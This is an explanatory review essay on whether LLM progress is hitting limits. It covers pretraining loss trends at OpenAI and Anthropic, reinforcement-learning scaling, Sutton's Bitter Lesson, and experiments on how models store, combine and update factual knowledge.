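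Developers reach the limit sooner because they train models on far more text than Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that leading models exceed such ratios by up to a hundred times, which makes a smaller model good enough to replace a larger one and saves money each time someone uses it. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, most of the estimated stock of text.

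*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to about four times was almost as good as training on new text, but further repetition helped less and less. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but they call it a crucial question because no one is producing another internet's worth of text.

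A shortage of text is still a weaker argument for a hard ceiling than it first seems. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model of unlimited size that read 300 trillion tokens once would have a loss of about 1.73, only 0.04 above the formula's minimum. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the data used to fit it, and a fall in loss from 1.81 to 1.73 may matter more than it looks.

Reports began to appear in late 2024 that developers were disappointed with the results of pretraining. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025,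 and many users found it a modest improvement for a very expensive model.

Sutskever went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling up to 2025, and said the field was now "back to the age of research". He thought a hundred times more scale would make models different but would not transform them. He said their main defect was that they generalise dramatically worse than people, who need far fewer examples to become competent. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models and not stall, but that something important would still be missing. On the narrow reading this is close to Krishna's position, but Sutskever expects research to find the missing part, and he didn't identify it as knowledge.

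### The acceleration of 2026

Outsiders could only guess at the laboratories' pretraining progress until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large dataset. He therefore regards progress in prediction as the key to progress in AI generally.

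Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 models on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These numbers are lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

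The loss fell very unevenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out OpenAI's strongest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Under the Chinchilla formula, one would expect the fall to slow, since each further hundredfold increase in computing power removes half as much loss as the last.

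The same chart supports the sceptics' view of 2024 and 2025. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. But the pause the sceptics described has since ended. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the record as confirmation that pretraining had remained productive while reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

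There are reasons for caution about the factor of seven. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the early progress would look slower than it was. The test consists only of code, so a model can improve on it just by training on more code.

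### Scale or better methods

A faster fall in loss supports the scaling-only view only if more data and computing power caused it. If OpenAI found better ways to train, the fall is evidence that LLMs can keep improving, but also that they need new methods to do so.

The published record can't settle this because it omits the computing power used for each model. Raschka says he would still like to see the same chart with computing power on its horizontal axis. A rough calculation shows how much the required increase in computing power depends on the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90, and the newest models are at about 0.80. If the unavoidable loss is 0.70, the avoidable part has halved, from 0.20 to 0.10, and by Chinchilla's exponents, achieving that through scale alone would have taken 100 times as much computing power. If the unavoidable loss is 0.60, about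 15 times as much would have been enough. A company as rich as OpenAI could realistically manage a 15-fold increase in two years, but a hundredfold increase would be very hard. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which assumption is nearer the truth.

The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump is mostly OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI solved those problems, released two years of accumulated research around March 2026 in a model code-named Spud, and then used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in similar terms. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, scale and ordinary research both contributed, and the steep slope won't last once OpenAI has caught up.

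Anthropic's disclosures point more clearly to methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan also repeated a colleague's statement that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2022 at around 2 × 10^25. Anthropic therefore far surpassed GPT-4 with less than five times the computation, mainly by using better methods, including reinforcement learning, better data and better pretraining.

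Patel and Han tried to measure which methods mattered, though on very small models. They took a published training recipe and a published collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models trained on the 2025 text needed a twelfth of the computing power to match the performance of models trained on the 2019 text. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44.

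The later text collections were better partly because they were larger. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while later ones drew on the whole web. But much of the gain came from selecting pages well, for example by training a second program to predict which ones would improve a model. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from careful selection because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think their experiment undervalues the recipes, since much research on model design has gone into letting training run at large scale without breaking down.

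Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many inventions help small models little and large models a great deal. In an example with invented numbers, a design cuts the cost of a small training run by a tenth and the cost of a run 100,000 times larger by three quarters. In such cases, scale and invention multiply each other's effects, so there is no correct way to divide the credit for performance between them.

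Scale alone therefore has not produced the recent progress, and the strict scaling-only view is probably wrong even about the past. On the middle reading, this gives Krishna's claim little support, because the publicly known improvements are better text, better optimisation and more efficient transformers. These all fit within what he called the current LLM path, and none of them fuses in knowledge by a separate route. More improvements may follow. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

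### Reinforcement learning as a second way to scale

Kaplan points out that Pachocki's measure, pretraining loss, leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's own models illustrate this. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Faisal reports both columns.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
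|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which many people took as proof that scaling had failed, gained 10 points, mostly from better pretraining. Larger models were still better, but by 2025 laboratories had found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the score more.

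Reinforcement learning was not the only reason for the gains in o1 and o3, because developers were also letting models use much more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, the training helps less with kinds of work it doesn't cover.

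The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, observes that the rate of progress at OpenAI and Anthropic increased only once each, by a factor of about two, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. The simplest explanation, in nostalgebraist's view, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If so, the method would have sped up each company's progress only once, but because the two increases came at different times, they would look from outside like a continuing acceleration.

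Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a counterpart to the Chinchilla law. In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, they found that success on held-back problems followed an S-shaped curve. In slightly altered symbols,

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning, C is the computing power used for it, R_max is the success rate at which the curve levels off, C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model has an R₀ of 20 percent, an R_max of 60 percent, a C_mid of 1,000 hours and an s of 1. It reaches 40 percent after 1,000 hours and 56 percent after 10,000, but the next 90,000 hours add less than 4 points, bringing it to just under 60 percent.

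The performance ceiling depends on the model, the training recipe and the set of problems, so developers can change it. Khatri and colleagues raised one ceiling from 52 to 61 percent by using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer. Larger models also had higher ceilings, but many other popular adjustments changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling. A laboratory that only adds computing power to one recipe will therefore stall, but it may avoid this if it keeps changing the model, the recipe and the problems. As with pretraining, the evidence is against relying on scaling alone, but it gives little reason to doubt that current methods can keep improving.

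### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A ceiling would matter more if reinforcement learning could only bring out what a model had already learned in pretraining. Raschka says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training lets the model access it. The best-known evidence is from Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given hundreds.

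For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems in 2 percent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could then solve one problem in 90 percent of its attempts and never solve the other, because training has made it stick to the approach that earned rewards. Its average success rate on a single attempt would rise from 2 percent to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, however, the base model would be 99.4 percent likely to solve each problem, while the trained model would solve only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they examined made good reasoning more likely but narrowed its range.

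Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Nvidia disagreed in *ProRL*. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and took measures to keep it from settling on one approach too early. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The model improved most on tasks where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics problems, where the original was already strong, they saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues had described.

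The two results are compatible. Short training on familiar material mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer training on unfamiliar material can add something new, at least in a small model. What counts as "new" is ambiguous, since a model that learns to combine ten familiar steps in an order it would otherwise never have found has learned something useful even if it already knew each step. Neither experiment came close to the scale of the systems that produced new mathematics in 2026. Raising a success rate from 2 percent to 90 percent would also matter a great deal for AGI even if the model learned nothing new, because a system that is right once in fifty attempts is of little practical use unless its answers are very easy to check.

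Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI, had expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would be enough for AGI, but came to think that AGI probably needed more. He left the company in January 2026 and explained his reasons on Jacob Effron's podcast Unsupervised Learning. His main concern was that a model that fails at a task has no good way to learn from the failure and get unstuck. His doubts deserve more weight than most because he worked on the method himself, although they predate the advances of 2026. The missing ability he described is continual learning, which supplying models with established facts would not provide.

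### The Bitter Lesson

The strongest general argument against Krishna's remedy comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, he wrote, and general methods that can use ever more computing power overtake the hand-built ones. He considered search and learning to be the two methods that can do this.

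His evidence comes from the history of AI. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

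Krishna wants to give models the hard knowledge that people have already discovered. Sutton recommends the opposite. He ends his essay by asking for machines that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered".

Sutton is nevertheless critical of LLMs. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Because they have no goal in the world, he said, they have no way to find out whether they were right. He sees training on human text as another way of building in human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, as search overtook chess programs built on human knowledge. Sutton and Krishna therefore agree that LLMs are not enough, but they disagree about whether LLMs contain too much human knowledge, as Sutton thinks, or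 too little, as Krishna does.

Reinforcement learning addresses part of Sutton's criticism, because a model that writes a program and learns from whether it runs has a goal and a source of truth. But this learning stops when the developer releases the model, and Sutton wants systems to keep learning while they are in use. The learning also starts from a model already trained on human text, a step he thinks is unnecessary.

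The Bitter Lesson generalises from a few fields, chosen by someone who already knew which methods had won there, and even its best example only partly supports it. The 1997 chess program won mainly through search, but it probably would have lost without the openings and rules for judging positions that its engineers had developed with grandmasters' help. The lesson also applies to some kinds of built-in knowledge more than others. Sutton objects to building in rules that tell a program how to reason, which can stop it from finding a better way. A table of boiling points, by contrast, doesn't restrict a model's reasoning, and more computing power doesn't make it obsolete.

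## Experiments on how language models store, combine and update knowledge

Krishna thinks LLMs need a new way to take in knowledge, so it matters whether weights trained on text hold facts in a usable form. A model that has read a table of boiling points, for example, may still be unable to use it. Researchers usually test this with invented facts, because with a real fact it is hard to tell whether the model worked out the answer or saw it somewhere in trillions of tokens of training text.

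### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage with biographies of people who don't exist. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random and wrote them up in varied English sentences. Random choices make the amount of information easy to calculate. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, and picking one of them takes

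log₂(67,200) ≈ 16 bits

or 16 yes-or-no answers. One person's details came to about 47 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on up to 20 million such people, calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored, and divided by its number of parameters.

Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training had presented each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it had presented each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. The models could also answer questions about the facts they were trained on, so they had not just memorised sentences.

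When only one training token in eight came from useful text, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 presentations as they did without the irrelevant text. With a special token in front of every useful passage, they stored half as much, because they learned which source contained useful knowledge. A web address such as wikipedia.org can serve the same purpose as the token.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. A model can therefore predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the task, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for models that had to memorise random labels.

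Even at the higher figure, a model with 8 billion parameters could store only about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained models of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which allows 0.002 bits per token, so such a model could copy little of its training text. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise passages until they reach their storage limit, then lose some of that detail as they learn general patterns.

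Model size is therefore not a serious obstacle to putting established knowledge into an LLM. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a very large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The largest models are already about that size. Repetition is the harder requirement, because much specialist knowledge appears in only a few documents. The hallucination theorems concern the extreme case of facts that appear only once.

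### The reversal curse

A model may store a fact but be able to recall it in only one direction. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son (*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, 2023). Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). In their main experiment, as described in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they invented celebrities and fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a smaller set of text) on sentences about them. A model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". When a prompt began with that description instead of her name, the model was no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

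Next-token training explains the result, because the sentence trains the model to produce the film after the name, not the name after the film. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the test is fair only for relations with a true inverse. "Mother of" has one, but "eagles are birds" does not imply that birds are eagles.

Researchers have found several remedies that change only the training. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure to word order rather than a misunderstanding of inverse relations, because training on both orders largely removed it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversals. Ma, Huang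 and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversals from near zero to 50 percent by adding statements that contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

A model that passes the test may have stored the fact separately in each direction rather than as one flexible record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training text so that a model had to recover them from the text on both sides. A version of Google's Gemma with 4 billion parameters then answered 45 percent of reversed questions about celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When they never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, the score fell to zero. Inside the model, the fact and its reverse looked no more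 closely related than two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the reverse as a second entry, although their method could have missed a more complicated link.

The remedies thus prevent much of the failure but don't fix its cause, and they require extra training for something people can often do without it. The tests used models with at most a few billion parameters, so they don't show how often the largest models of 2026 still fail.

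### Facts in the context window and facts in the weights

Models have no such trouble with facts in their context window. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its context window. On the celebrity reversals, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while the model with the documents in context was nearly perfect. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose the wrong names it had learned to produce during training.

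A richer test used nonsense words for 110 categories of animals and objects. A model told that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony, just as dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals. Putting the documents in the context window still gave better results than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals here, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related statements. Both methods did poorly when the documents stated only which larger group a category belonged to and the model had to infer the rest.

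Because the model and the facts were the same in both conditions, the experiment shows that Gemini could draw the inferences but had difficulty doing so when fine-tuning had put the facts in its weights. The experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining, in which a model sees an important fact many times, in many wordings and next to related facts.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a remedy. They put the training documents in the context window, had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that linked one document to another, and added this text to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than keeping the original documents in the context window. The method uses more computing power during training, and the categories with only one known fact remained hard. Still, by May 2025, researchers could make new knowledge in the weights more usable with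 only an LLM and more training. The method makes correct answers more likely but does not guarantee them, whereas Krishna's "deterministic piece" would.

### Questions that need two facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether language models can combine two facts from their training. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the invented city of Showing. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question, which in this example is where Russ's spouse was born. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. On these, the models did well on questions about each fact, and on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the combined questions.

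The failure disappeared when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Models also often succeeded if they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. For example, after learning that the favourite programming language of a fictional character, Kevin, is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against treating the failure on invented facts as a fundamental limit. They also warn that models may succeed on real facts by recalling the combined answer, which may appear in the training text.

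One explanation depends on the order of the layers. A transformer that answers immediately has to find Hay in an early layer so that a later layer can look up the birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a small eight-layer transformer and found that its lower layers did identify the middle person. But when the model learned a fact in isolation, the lower layers already produced the answer, and the upper layers learned only to pass it on. The upper layers could not look up a second fact unless training had included that fact in some combined question.

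This suggests running the same layers twice, so that the layers that look up facts run again. Zhang and colleagues found that such a looped transformer answered every type of two-step question they tested. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used a harder test, in which the middle person had never appeared in any combined question, and both looped and standard models failed almost completely. Two versions of a new looped design succeeded when trained only on the answers, but when Zhang and Chen trained the design on every token, as developers train LLMs, its accuracy rose and then declined.

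Adding training examples that combine facts helps a model answer new two-step questions only about the subjects of those examples. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model, on text about 100,000 invented people. Without these examples, it correctly answered about 97 percent of questions about single facts but only 1 percent of two-step questions. With them, it correctly answered up to 76 percent of new two-step questions about people who had appeared in the examples, but still only about 1 percent of those about everyone else. A model six times larger did no better without the examples.

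Somewhat larger models struggle too. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. Each question gave three people's birth years, paired each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of the second group. The best models scored about 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three years, but most of this advantage vanished when 500 unrelated tokens surrounded the facts. Allen-Zhu thought larger models might well learn the skill, and recommended including reasoning examples early in pretraining.

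Much larger models have learned to combine facts internally, at least for well-known facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
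| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The two stronger models received meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave them more tokens to compute with. This raised Gemini's score on two steps from 46 to 60 percent. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, and Greenblatt sees a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

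How well models combine facts also depends on the type of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined facts correctly 80 percent of the time when the middle step was a country, but 5 percent when it was a year.

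*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scored 100 percent on a test of chained lookups with up to ten steps, compared with 63 percent for GPT-5.5. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 new prompts to make sure that Astra had not seen the questions before. In one group, the model had to identify a city, recall the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number.

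| How the question identified the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This test was informal, but it clearly showed that Astra can combine several facts without writing anything down and that it becomes less reliable as the chain grows.

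Astra may be a looped transformer. The Information reported this shortly before the release, and Raschka considers it highly likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Raschka credits Astra's performance mostly to better training methods and data. If looping did help, it would be a useful test of Krishna's terms, because it changes how an LLM uses its stored knowledge without adding a separate store. The technique dates from 2018, so it was among the known technologies of 2025.

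In ordinary use, a model can avoid this problem by writing out its steps. The problem matters more when nobody has asked a question that joins the two facts. A scientist may notice that a result in one paper explains a puzzle in another, but if a model can't connect the two internally, nothing obvious would prompt it to write about the connection. The experiments measure answers to direct questions, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models can notice such connections.

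### Whether prediction produces a model of the world

Another series of experiments tested whether a network trained only to predict sequences learns what produced them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares.

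A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed Othello-GPT's internal numbers to flip a disc on the board those numbers represented. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the network tracked the board and used it to choose moves, but it doesn't show that the network could use its representation of the board for any other task.

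Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested that ability in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets until it predicted them very accurately, then gave it a small amount of data from a related task and watched how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples of the force on a planet should have led it towards

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Instead, its predictions of force fitted a nonsensical formula. The network had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, without finding the law that explains them. When Vafa and colleagues applied their method to Othello, the networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which suggests that they had learned just enough about the board for the original task.

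*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the transformer was about the size of GPT-2 and was trained on up to 20 billion tokens. It looks for the cause of the failure in the assumptions built into a network's design and training. LLMs are also trained on text that states Newton's law in thousands of places, and they can apply it without rediscovering it from orbits. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether LLMs can use known science. It is better evidence that a network can predict accurately without discovering a new scientific law, which gives some support to Krishna's wish to supply hard knowledge directly.

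### The collapse on long puzzles

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down concerns tasks in which the model may write out every step. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes

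2^n − 1 moves

so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles but began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Past a certain size they also wrote less, as though giving up.

Critics objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several leading models of the time solved a 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy when asked for a program that prints the moves. The program took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full list has 32,767 moves. Apple's test also included some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

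*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests to address these objections. When the river crossings were all solvable, models solved very large ones. They still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when they could work through it in stages. The Apple researchers replied to the objection about output limits that, with 10 disks, the first wrong move usually came within the first 100 moves, long before a model reached that limit.

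The critics were therefore right about the river crossings, but Apple was right that the Hanoi failures were real. A model that can write a correct program for the Hanoi puzzle has learned how to solve it, but can't reliably carry out the method move by move. Small error rates compound over a long calculation, so a model would need 99.93 percent accuracy on each move to complete all 1,023 moves half the time.

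Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving models the plan and the necessary knowledge, so they only had to execute the steps. The models still failed on long tasks, and they made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones. Larger models were just as prone to this, but models that reasoned before each answer were much less so and could execute far longer tasks.

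Software around the model can reduce errors further. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had several copies of a small OpenAI model vote on each one. The system completed more than a million moves without a mistake. Its designers supplied the strategy, so the result is weak evidence about planning, but it shows that an imperfect model can carry out a very long procedure if something catches its errors.

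The 2026 results without a chain of thought show uneven progress on puzzles. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 37 percent of problems on the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi, and GPT-6 Astra solved 70 percent. The share solved rose from 34 to 78 percent on chess puzzles, but only from 25 to 31 percent on sudoku, which people also do badly in their heads. The models Apple tested, by contrast, could write out their reasoning.

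### Why it is hard to change what a model knows

Better training has reduced the failures on reversals and two-step questions, but making lasting changes to a finished model has proved harder. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and found that it quickly lost the first skill.

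It happens because facts share weights. In a simplified picture, part of a layer works like a lookup table stored in a grid of weights, *W*. The layer receives a list of numbers, *k*, that represents the subject of a question, and multiplying by *W* gives another list, *v*, that represents the answer. To replace the old answer with a new one, *v*\*, one can set

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

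The subject *k* now produces *v*\* exactly. But for any other subject, *k*′, the output shifts by

(v\* − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

The shift is zero only if the model's internal representations of the two subjects don't overlap. If they overlap by a tenth, a tenth of the change carries over to the other answer. One small shift does little harm, but fine-tuning makes many changes. Pretraining corrects the resulting errors because old facts keep coming up, but they go uncorrected when developers later train only on new text.

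Forgetting was also a problem in the experiments on two-step questions. Balesni and colleagues taught their facts in separate stages and had to go through the stages twice to limit it. In some of the GPT-2 runs by Karmim and colleagues, accuracy on single facts about people who weren't in the combined examples fell from 97 percent to about 40 percent, probably because the new examples crowded out those people's biographies.

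The formula also explains why correcting one fact in a model doesn't correct the facts that follow from it. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a more careful version of the formula to change single facts, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The change spreads to subjects that the model represents similarly, but the fact's logical consequences may be represented quite differently. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested this with chains of facts. For example, a model edited to name a new British prime minister should also give a different answer when asked who the prime minister's spouse is. Models usually repeated the edited fact correctly but often got such follow-up questions wrong.

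One would expect this from models that store a fact and its reverse as separate entries. If a model has memorised both who the prime minister is and who the prime minister is married to, both need correcting when the prime minister changes. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) got better results by stating the new fact in the prompt than by changing the weights. The context window is therefore the better place for facts that change often, such as prices and office-holders.

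Skills and long experience are harder to put in a prompt, and researchers have tried several ways of changing the weights without damaging the model. The simplest is to mix old training text with the new, which works but uses more computing power and requires access to the old text. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on written examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning keeps the model's outputs closer to those of the original model.

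*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own study notes. The model reads a passage and writes out its implications, and a program fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the notes that lead to the best answers when the model can no longer see the passage. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5 percent of questions after fine-tuning on the passage alone and 47 percent after training on its own notes. SEAL goes further than the remedy of Lampinen and colleagues because the model learns which inferences are worth writing down. But SEAL did not prevent forgetting, and the model's answers about earlier passages got worse as it trained on more of them.

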